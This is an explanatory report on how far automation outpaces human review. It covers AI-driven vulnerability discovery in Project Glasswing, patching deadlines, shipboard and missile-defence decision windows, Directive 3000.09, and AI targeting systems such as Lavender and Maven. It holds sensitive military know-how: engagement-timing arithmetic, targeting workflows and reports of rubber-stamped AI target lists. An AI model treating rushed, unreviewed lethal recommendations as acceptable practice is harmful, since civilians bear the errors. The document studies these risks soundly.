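Automated defence grew in scale in April 2026, when Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. About 150 more organisations joined in June, many of them in power, water and health care, and by then many partners were also using the model to write patches (Anthropic's *Expanding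 Project Glasswing* (2026)).

Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The May column below comes from the company's update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November column comes from the dashboard itself, which tracks the results (Anthropic, 2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
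|---|---|---|
| Found by the models, mostly unchecked | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled to 4,458. Clearing them at the same pace would take nearly four years, even if no new reports arrived. Some projects may have fixed flaws without saying so, which would make the true backlog smaller.

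People are the bottleneck at almost every stage. Outside security firms check findings by trying to reproduce them, and by November they had reviewed only one candidate in six. Serious flaws then took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code can go much faster. Users of a commercial tool based on a weaker model patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, about 100 a day.

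The benefit of the open-source effort is disputed. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, points out that Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed and 1,654 as duplicates. The curl project's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws and confirmed six, all of low severity. Anthropic's figure of 94 per cent valid findings covers only those that outside firms had checked, but 63 per cent of the reports that maintainers received had not been through this check.

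But Cornelißen (2026) replies in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products quietly, and none of that work appears in the ledger. The dashboard also lists 629 patches, nearly three times as many as the ledger lists for the same date. VulnCheck's low figure is therefore weak evidence about the project as a whole, though its evidence that unchecked reports burden volunteers is convincing.

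Maintainers have good reason not to accept machine-written patches automatically, because a faulty patch to a widely used library would spread to everyone who installs it, much as the CrowdStrike file did. Machines now do most of the work of finding flaws, but people still decide which patches to release.

### How long defenders have to install a patch

A published patch also helps attackers, who can study it to find out what it repairs. Everyone who hasn't installed it is then in a race with them. Several organisations try to measure this race, and their results differ widely. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* traces Mandiant's estimate back to 2018. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) and Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* give their own counts. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American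 national security publication, cites a fourth measure, the Zero Day Clock.

| What it measures | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time from patch to exploitation (Mandiant) | 63 days in 2018 | −7 days in 2025 |
| Median time from public listing to evidence of exploitation (Garrity) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in early 2026 |
| Median time until the US government lists a flaw as exploited (Rapid7) | 8.5 days | 5 days |
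| Mean time from disclosure to first exploit (Zero Day Clock) | One month in 2025 | One day in 2026 |

A negative figure means that, on average, attackers were using flaws before patches existed, but the average can mislead. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean is −7 days, even though installing patches quickly would have protected against nine of the ten.

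Garrity's count of individual flaws is less alarming. Of 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, 23 per cent showed signs of exploitation by the day they were publicly listed, down from 29 per cent in 2025. About 200 newly listed flaws came under attack within a month, hardly more than in the two previous years, although the number of listed flaws had grown by 45 per cent in six months. Attackers are getting faster, but by mid-2026 AI had not produced a matching rise in exploited flaws. The Zero Day Clock's forecast of one minute by 2028 extrapolates from a few very steep years, so its date deserves little weight.

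Officials have responded by shortening deadlines. On 10 June 2026 CISA, the agency that oversees the security of US civilian government networks, issued a directive on patching, partly because AI may give defenders less time (CISA (2026)). Agencies previously had weeks to fix the most urgent flaws and now have three days. Urgency depends on whether the flaw is open to the internet, whether attackers are known to be using it, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. Cloud companies that serve the federal government must adopt matching rules by 7 December (FedRAMP (2026)).

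Three days is a hard target. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited flaws in 2025, and the median fix took 43 days, according to figures CyberScoop quotes. CISA makes the target more realistic by letting agencies postpone most other fixes. At one large agency it examined, 1 per cent of flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade.

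Three days still leaves time for a person to test a patch, so the new deadline is far slower than machine speed. Even installing patches in three seconds would not help against attackers who got in before the patch existed. For this case, the directive requires agencies, in some situations, to check whether someone has already broken in. For flaws without a patch, defenders depend on the automatic blocking and isolation they already use.

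### Whether human review still means anything

The Cipher Brief article argues that many people who are officially in the loop no longer decide anything. AI can make observing and orienting almost instant, but the whole loop still moves only as fast as the person who decides. If that person redoes the AI's work, the speed is lost. If not, they can only check whether the result looks plausible, and under pressure they will approve nearly everything. Human review then delays the organisation's response without making it safer.

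The article's best example involves no AI. Microsoft had engineers in China maintain cloud systems for the US government and hired Americans, whom it called "digital escorts", to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering. The article recommends that organisations either slow or narrow the work until people can properly review it, or admit that the system is autonomous and design its controls accordingly.

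Project Glasswing shows that review can still matter a lot. By late May reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. They rejected 165 as not real and did not confirm the high rating of another 493, so they disagreed with the model in 38 per cent of cases. They could do this because they let a backlog build up. If Anthropic had asked them to get through all 37,966 candidates in the time they spent on the first 6,376, each would have received about a sixth of the attention, and review might well have become the formality the article describes.

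*Achieving True Cybersecurity Is Impossible*, published in The National Interest, makes the more sweeping objection that automated network defence is as likely to destroy a country as to save it. The article also raises the question of when speed is an advantage, which advocates of automation often skip. Speed is fairly clearly an advantage against a program as fast as NotPetya. The article's warnings about biased algorithms and about rivals pushing each other to abandon restraint apply better to weapons than to spam filters.

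The automation rule can also show how good a reviewer has to be. Let q be the share of mistaken actions that the reviewer would catch. Waiting for the reviewer is worthwhile only if

q(1 − p)F > pL

On the earlier figures, it isn't worth waiting for a reviewer before isolating a computer, because the delay costs $10,000 and catching every mistake would save $4,900. Before a counterstrike, a reviewer who catches only one mistake in 900 saves more than the delay costs. But that reviewer would still approve almost every mistaken strike, so an organisation that can't find a better one should not strike back at all.

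## Physical systems that must respond in seconds

When security software blocks a harmless file, someone can restore it. A warship's defences have just as little time to act, but their mistakes can kill people. The time available for a decision depends on the speed and distance of the incoming threat, so simple arithmetic can test the claim that people are too slow.

### How long a ship has

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, and the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. The radar can first see it at a distance of roughly

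D ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where D is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. With the radar at 20 metres and the missile at five, D is 27.6 km. The ship moves so slowly that the closing speed is practically the missile's own speed, v. The time left for a decision is then

W = D/v − detection − identification − interception

Suppose the crew need eight seconds to detect and track the missile and ten to identify it. They want to hit it at least 3 km away so that the wreckage doesn't strike the ship. An interceptor averaging 600 metres a second needs five seconds to travel that far, and the crew also lose the time the missile would take to cover the last 3 km. These figures are assumed, but they aren't extreme.

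| Seconds | Subsonic missile (300 m/s) | Supersonic missile (900 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92.1 | 30.7 |
| Detection | 8 | 8 |
| Identification | 10 | 10 |
| Interception | 15 | 8.3 |
| **Left for a decision** | **59.1** | **4.4** |

A trained officer can approve or refuse a launch in 59 seconds, but in 4.4 seconds can do little more than go along with what the computer proposes. If the crew also want time for a second shot in case the first misses, the time to decide falls to about 44 seconds for the slower missile. For the faster one, even an instant decision would leave too little time for a second shot.

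The time to respond depends on the defender's equipment as well as the missile. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same supersonic missile from 235 km away, more than four minutes before impact. The ship would still need an interceptor and a way to guide it beyond the ship's horizon.

A crew may fail to respond even when it has a minute to do so. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two subsonic Exocet missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship's close-in gun was on standby and never fired, and the missiles killed 37 sailors.

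### What the machine may do by itself

That gun was a Phalanx, the last layer of defence on many American and allied ships. It has its own radar, and in automatic mode it searches for targets, identifies those heading for the ship, and fires at them. Its range is about 1.5 km, which a supersonic missile crosses in 1.7 seconds. A person can stop the gun, but in practice people decide only whether to switch on automatic mode.

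On 25 February 1991 Iraq fired a Silkworm missile towards the American battleship Missouri. The British destroyer Gloucester shot it down after an officer judged, with perhaps a minute and a half to spare, that the dot on his radar was a missile and not a returning American aircraft. The American frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun locked onto the cloud of metal strips that the Missouri had released as a decoy, and several of its rounds hit the battleship. The episode shows that people can get a hard case right in under two minutes, though a single case is little evidence of whether people or machines decide better.

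Aegis connects a ship's radars, computers and longer-range missiles. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes how crews program it with "doctrine statements". These set out which combinations of speed, height, course and other features count as a threat, and how the ship should respond to each. The crew can require a person to approve every launch. The most automatic setting, Auto-Special, is a small-scale form of pre-delegation, in which the ship fires at whatever meets the conditions unless somebody intervenes.

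Patriot, a land-based system, defends against both aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies the objects it tracks on radar by how they fly. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to order each engagement. In automatic mode, the system engages targets on its own unless the operator intervenes to stop a mistaken engagement. The automatic mode is mainly for ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast, and sometimes in too large a number, for people to handle individually.

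### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. It fired on the order of its captain, Will Rogers, not in an automatic mode.

According to the American investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, about three minutes and 40 seconds passed between Rogers's first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and his decision to fire. In that time:

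- One operator reported an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner was sending a civilian code.
- Somebody checked the timetable of commercial flights and missed this one, which had left 27 minutes late.
- The ship sent warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that an airliner can't receive.
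- Crew members called out that the aircraft was descending towards them. The ship's own recordings show it climbing steadily.

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had misread its data. He thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led them to distort the data without realising it. The design also made the data harder to read, because the large displays left out altitude and operators had to read it from a small screen beside them.

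Rogers had meant to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but to gain time he waited until it was about half that distance. At the airliner's speed, this gave him roughly another minute and a half, but no one used it to correct the reported altitude. The captain of the frigate Sides, which was nearby and tracking the same aircraft, did not consider it a threat. A shortage of time therefore only partly explains the disaster. Rogers was also in the middle of a gun battle, 14 months after sailors on the Stark had died because their ship did not fire.

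The Iranian and American governments moved at their usual pace. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the United States agreed to pay the victims' families in 1996. The ship's crew had only minutes to decide, but that did not force leaders in Tehran or Washington to decide as quickly. This is some evidence that fast weapons need not make political crises fast, even when the harm is terrible.

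### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March, and both crew members died. Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the operators believed it was heading for them.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they could not easily check with others. The Tornado did not answer their electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault on board. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering types from around the world, and the operators' training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting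 false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the operators had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The operators felt they had to act at once, and they would have been right if the missile had been real. But the alarm was false, and waiting a few more seconds might have given the machine enough time to correct itself.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Scharre's account, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case the missile was real. The battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready, without a separate order to shoot.

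In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot missile defence a substantial success. But it also found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust it. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, and Iraq's was light. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when the coalition flew 41,000 aircraft sorties.

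Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, an error rate that would look excellent in a test. But Patriot had only nine real missiles to shoot at, so friendly aircraft made up two of its 11 targets, or 18 per cent. An automatic mode that is safe enough during a mass attack may therefore be much too dangerous when there are few missiles to intercept.

Better technology has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024 the Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. Both aviators ejected and survived.

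### Relays that act within limits set by engineers

Civilian engineers have used machines to make split-second decisions for about a century. The protective relays that Sandworm tried to disable near Kyiv in 2016 measure the current and voltage on a line and signal a breaker to open when they detect a fault. No operator could do this before the equipment burned. A fast relay takes roughly one cycle of the alternating current, or 17 milliseconds in North America, and the breaker takes a few cycles more.

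People decide beforehand what counts as a fault and how long the relay should wait. For a common type that responds to excess current, the standard curve is

t = k × 0.14 / ((I/Iₛ)^0.02 − 1)

Here I is the measured current, Iₛ is the threshold the engineer chose, and k adjusts the delay. With k at 0.1, a current of twice the threshold trips the breaker after one second, and a current of ten times the threshold trips it after 0.3 seconds. The delay gives the relay nearest the fault time to act first, so the others don't cut off more customers than necessary.

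The arrangement works well because the relay's job is narrow, engineers can test it, and a wrong decision usually causes only a short interruption. Many breakers close again automatically in case the fault was only a lightning strike. Under the automation rule, these are strong reasons to let the machine act.

Relay settings that are sensible for one line can be wrong for the whole grid. On 14 August 2003, lines in Ohio sagged into trees and failed one after another, which put more and more load on the remaining lines. Just before 4:06 pm, a relay on a major line responded to heavy current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit, and disconnected the line as its settings required. Within about seven minutes, the failure had spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario, leaving some 50 million people without power.

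The joint American and Canadian inquiry also found that people had time to act before events moved at machine speed. The local utility's alarm software had stopped working almost two hours earlier, and its operators did not know. They could have reduced the load deliberately while the lines were still holding. People in Ukraine in 2015 also had a long time to act before the machine-speed part began.

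### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Cheap attack drones in Ukraine need automation because jamming tends to cut the radio link near the target and close to the ground, not because a pilot would be too slow. A small drone flying at 30 metres a second takes 33 seconds to cover the last kilometre to a tank, which is plenty of time for a pilot to steer or turn away. The pilot chooses a target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks it and steers towards it after the link fails. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) calls this "last mile targeting" and distinguishes it from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement.

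Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These gains explain why the technology spread quickly. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits.

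The person still chooses the target but can no longer change that decision. If a civilian car pulls up beside the tank in the last ten seconds, nobody can call the drone off.

Defence against drones is also becoming more automatic. In late 2025 NATO countries on the alliance's eastern flank began to receive Merops, an American system whose small interceptor drones can close in on a target without a radio or satellite link. A long-range attack drone flies at only about 50 metres a second, so if radar detects it 20 km away, the defenders have 400 seconds to respond. If a hundred arrived together, a single operator would have four seconds for each. This shortage of time comes from the number of drones, so more operators would relieve it, but they would not give a ship more time against a single supersonic missile.

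For the Pentagon, the slow part has been acquiring counter-drone weapons in the first place. A memo from Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth aims to reform the historically lengthy approvals for buying and fielding them (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

### Interceptors in orbit

Space-based missile defence would leave the least time for a decision of great political weight. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for orbital interceptors that could hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. The programme is now called Golden Dome.

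The engines of a solid-fuel intercontinental missile burn for about three minutes. If satellites need 45 seconds to detect the missile and work out its course, and an interceptor has to arrive 15 seconds before the engines stop, the interceptor has 120 seconds to fly. At an average of 4 km a second, it could reach targets up to 480 km away. If a person takes 30 of those seconds to decide, its range falls to 360 km.

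The area that one interceptor covers is proportional to the square of its reach. Allowing half a minute for human judgement would shrink that area to (360/480)² ≈ 0.56 of what it was, so the country would need about 1.8 times as many interceptors to cover the same ground. The extra cost would be very large for a constellation of hundreds or thousands of satellites, and this will create pressure to save money by letting software fire.

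A mistake here could also be more serious than one over a ship. In its first minute or so, a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a missile. Destroying another nuclear power's rocket as it climbed would be a political act, even if a program did it under rules officials had approved years earlier. But an interceptor that destroys a missile kills no one directly, and failing to fire could let a missile destroy a city. Whether to automate depends on how often false alarms would occur, and nobody can know that before the system exists.

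### What becomes of the buffers

Preparing a missile attack, unlike a cyber attack, doesn't require months inside the victim's systems. The attacker builds and tests the missiles at home, and once they are in range, an attack can begin within minutes of an order. But other countries can still see forces moving into position. Ships take days to reach a distant coast, and an army gathering at a border shows up on satellite pictures, so governments usually know that a crisis is coming, even if a ship's crew gets no warning of a particular missile.

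For a radar crew, attribution means working out what an object is and whether it is heading towards them. They don't need to know which government sent it. They often get the right answer immediately, but when they get it wrong, they act on it before anybody can gather more evidence.

People approve the response before the radar detects anything. Rules of engagement give a captain the right to defend the ship, and doctrine statements or relay settings turn general rules into numbers. All the deliberation happens while people write these rules and settings, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they anticipated the right circumstances. Patriot's designers planned for a heavy missile attack, but its operators had to use it in crowded airspace.

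Of the buffers, tolerable harm disappears most completely in these systems. The crew may die if it waits too long, and passengers may die if it acts too soon, so neither error can be undone.

Yet physical systems have some limits that software such as the faulty CrowdStrike file does not. A malfunctioning Phalanx can hit only what comes within a kilometre or two, and at its fastest rate it fires all 1,550 rounds in about 21 seconds. A Patriot launcher loaded with the older, larger missiles holds only four. Someone then has to bring more ammunition, and by that time people will have noticed the mistake. The time a weapon takes to travel also protects everyone far away. Large numbers of cheap drones weaken the limit on ammunition, but not the limit on distance.

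### Directive 3000.09

The United States sets its rules for such weapons in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call this the most commonly cited definition.

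A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select individual targets or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. A drone that steers itself onto the tank its pilot picked is therefore semi-autonomous, even if the pilot can do little during its final approach, while a drone sent to find and destroy any tank of a given model in an area is autonomous.

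The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

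Systems like Phalanx do not need the senior review. The directive exempts weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as an operator supervises them and they select equipment, not people, as targets. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The rules are loosest for the weapons that must respond fastest, which is reasonable because those weapons are local and defensive. But the directive also requires that a supervising operator be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. With 1.7 seconds available, an operator can do little about the first burst but can prevent a second.

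The directive does not cover cyber capabilities. Its rules apply to a drone that bombs a power station but not to a program that destroys the same station by sending commands to its computers.

It is hard to tell how strict the review has been. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no programme had been autonomous and lethal enough to qualify, or some had received waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the risks. Eisner (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that a congressional watchdog reported that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines.

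On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that month, worried that a rapid update might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement, and asked how the Pentagon would prevent this (Gallego, 2026).

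Congress may put some of the rules into law. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would forbid AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also create a record of failures and near misses, which would be useful because when a weapon locks onto the wrong target but nobody fires, there is no wreckage for an inquiry to examine. The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

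The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. An internal memo sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to reach initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the Pentagon keeps to the president's timetable, it will have reviewed the directive at least once more by then.

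## AI-assisted targeting: human approval when decisions come in large numbers

A warship's crew may have four seconds to decide whether to fire at a missile. An officer who approves bombing targets usually has much longer for any one building, but may have a thousand to get through. The number of decisions can therefore leave people without time to deliberate, even when no single decision is urgent.

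The lists come from decision-support systems, which recommend actions or targets but leave the formal decision to a person. Because a person approves each target, these systems do not meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

### From sensor data to an approved target

The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a US Air Force officer, describes how such software combined hundreds of intelligence sources during the 2026 war with Iran. Maven ranked the targets, with Anthropic's Claude as an extra layer of reasoning.

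Analysts then check whether the building or person is what the software suggests. Planners estimate how many civilians a strike might harm and choose a weapon. Lawyers may review the file, and a commander approves or rejects it.

Any of these people can stop a bad strike, but they are unlikely to if they look only at the information the software has already used. For example, an analyst who reads a summary compiled from an outdated record may find no contradictions in it.

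Before any file reaches a reviewer, somebody also has to choose the score above which a candidate becomes a target, if the system scores candidates. Lowering that threshold slightly can add thousands of names that nobody has looked at individually.

### How long a reviewer has

As an illustration, suppose 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift every day, without breaks for meals or handovers, and each target needs a check by only one reviewer. Together they have 20 × 12 × 3,600 = 864,000 seconds of review time a day.

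| Targets per day | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 1,000 | 864 seconds (about 14 minutes) |
| 10,000 | 86 seconds |

If a proper check takes half an hour, the team can handle 480 targets a day. Checking 10,000 would take 417 reviewers.

Reviewers can spend more time on some targets than on others. With 240 hours to review 1,000 targets, they could spend five minutes on each of 900 easy ones and 99 minutes on each of the other 100. This works only if they can tell which targets are easy, and a target with an outdated record may look very easy.

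More targets also mean more mistakes, even if the reviewers stay equally careful. If 1 per cent of the targets are wrong and reviewers catch 90 per cent of those, they approve one wrong target a day when they review 1,000 and ten when they review 10,000. If the rush at 10,000 halves the share they catch to 45 per cent, they approve 55.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

+972 Magazine's investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a program that used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. The program compared people with known members of the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be members too.

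About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, staff checked several hundred of the program's selections and found about 90 per cent correct. The sources said the army then told officers to treat the program's judgement more or less as an order. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, checking only that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

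At its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people. The 20 reviewers in the example above could review them all in less than a day at 20 seconds per name, but would need 77 days at half an hour per name. If one in ten was wrong, the list contained 3,700 mistakes. The real share probably varied, because the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and at lower thresholds the program also marked police officers and civil defence workers. Checking that the target was a man would not catch the most common error, in which a militant had given his phone to a son or brother.

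The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military may attack, and denies using AI to identify terrorists. Its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians in each case.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the magazine's sources are anonymous and that it could not verify their claims. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite later reporting by The Washington Post and conclude that the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, the most important decision was where to set the confidence threshold, and commanders had time to think about that.

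A second system, Gospel, recommends buildings instead of people. By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The Israeli military said AI had selected many of them and helped reduce civilian casualties. But an Israeli intelligence source had told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", as The Conversation reports. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

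Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tried to work out how much time Israel's military lawyers had to review targets. The air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he guesses that about ten lawyers were on duty at a time. He finds it implausible that they could review targets carefully at that pace. But ten lawyers reviewing 36 targets an hour would have almost 17 minutes for each, about 50 times the 20 seconds in the Lavender report. They may have had less time, since they may also have reviewed targets that nobody struck, but some of the targets had probably passed review before the war, which would have left more time for the rest.

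A former military lawyer named Cox replied to Elliott that not every target needs a lawyer, because well-trained commanders can recognise many problems themselves. But he also wrote that he had taken part in thousands of reviews, and that several times his concerns had prevented a strike that would have killed civilians. If one file in 1,000 contains a mistake of this kind, an army that strikes ten targets a day should expect such a mistake about every three months, while an army that strikes 1,000 a day should expect one every day.

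### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A Washington Institute article puts the American total at over 13,000 within 38 days, or about 340 a day. Israel averaged close to that in Gaza, with 320 a day over the first ten weeks. Maven supported almost all the American strikes.

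Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said that AI had cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds. Some of the benefits did not involve choosing targets. For example, warnings of Iranian threats reached pilots in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

Maven also reduced the number of people involved. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, an army corps with 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of over 2,000 people from the Iraq war. If the 20 handle as many targets as the 2,000 did, each person has a hundred times as many to consider.

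On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's figures. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. David Petraeus, a retired general, thinks a person made the final decision. He may well be right, but what that person looked at, and for how long, matters more.

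Haste alone does not explain this mistake. *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Шафирко, 2026), a report for Russian state television, cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the war, and recorded them in a digital tool, while the United States still listed the site as military. According to those sources, the tool was not linked to the official targeting database, so the commanders never learned that the site was now a school.

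A large number of targets is a much weaker excuse for an army that planned its attack than for one that has just come under attack. The United States chose when to start the war, and on the illustrative figures above, 20 people could have given all 1,000 first-day targets a fresh half-hour check in just over two days.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review targets that mistakes are bound to happen. Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, was more worried about false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies what militaries already do.

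Striking quickly also uses up the best targets. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In Gaza, one of +972's sources recalled superiors shouting for more targets after the army had used up the existing ones. A commander under that pressure may start to accept weaker evidence.

### Nominated, approved and struck

Figures for the two wars are easy to confuse, because some count recommendations and others count strikes.

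| | Nominated | Approved | Struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| People marked by Lavender | Up to 37,000, according to officers; the IDF denies that this was a target list | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| All Israeli targets in Gaza | Unpublished | Unpublished | 3,600 in 100 hours; over 22,000 by mid-December 2023 |
| American targets in Iran | Unpublished | Unpublished | Over 13,000 in 38 days |

The missing numbers would show how often reviewers rejected a recommended target. If an army struck 1,000 targets and its reviewers rejected another 500, the reviewers clearly affected what was struck. If they rejected only one, either the recommendations were excellent or the approval was a formality. To tell which, investigators would have to check afterwards how many of the approved targets were wrong.

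### Do trained people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is trusting a machine's advice too much, and algorithm aversion is rejecting that advice when it is correct. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

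Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft, with at most seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied who gave the advice and whether it was correct. They also varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

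The results below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

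Cadets were about half as likely as the public to be misled by the AI. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly treated the two differently. This is fairly encouraging evidence that people can learn how much to trust a machine.

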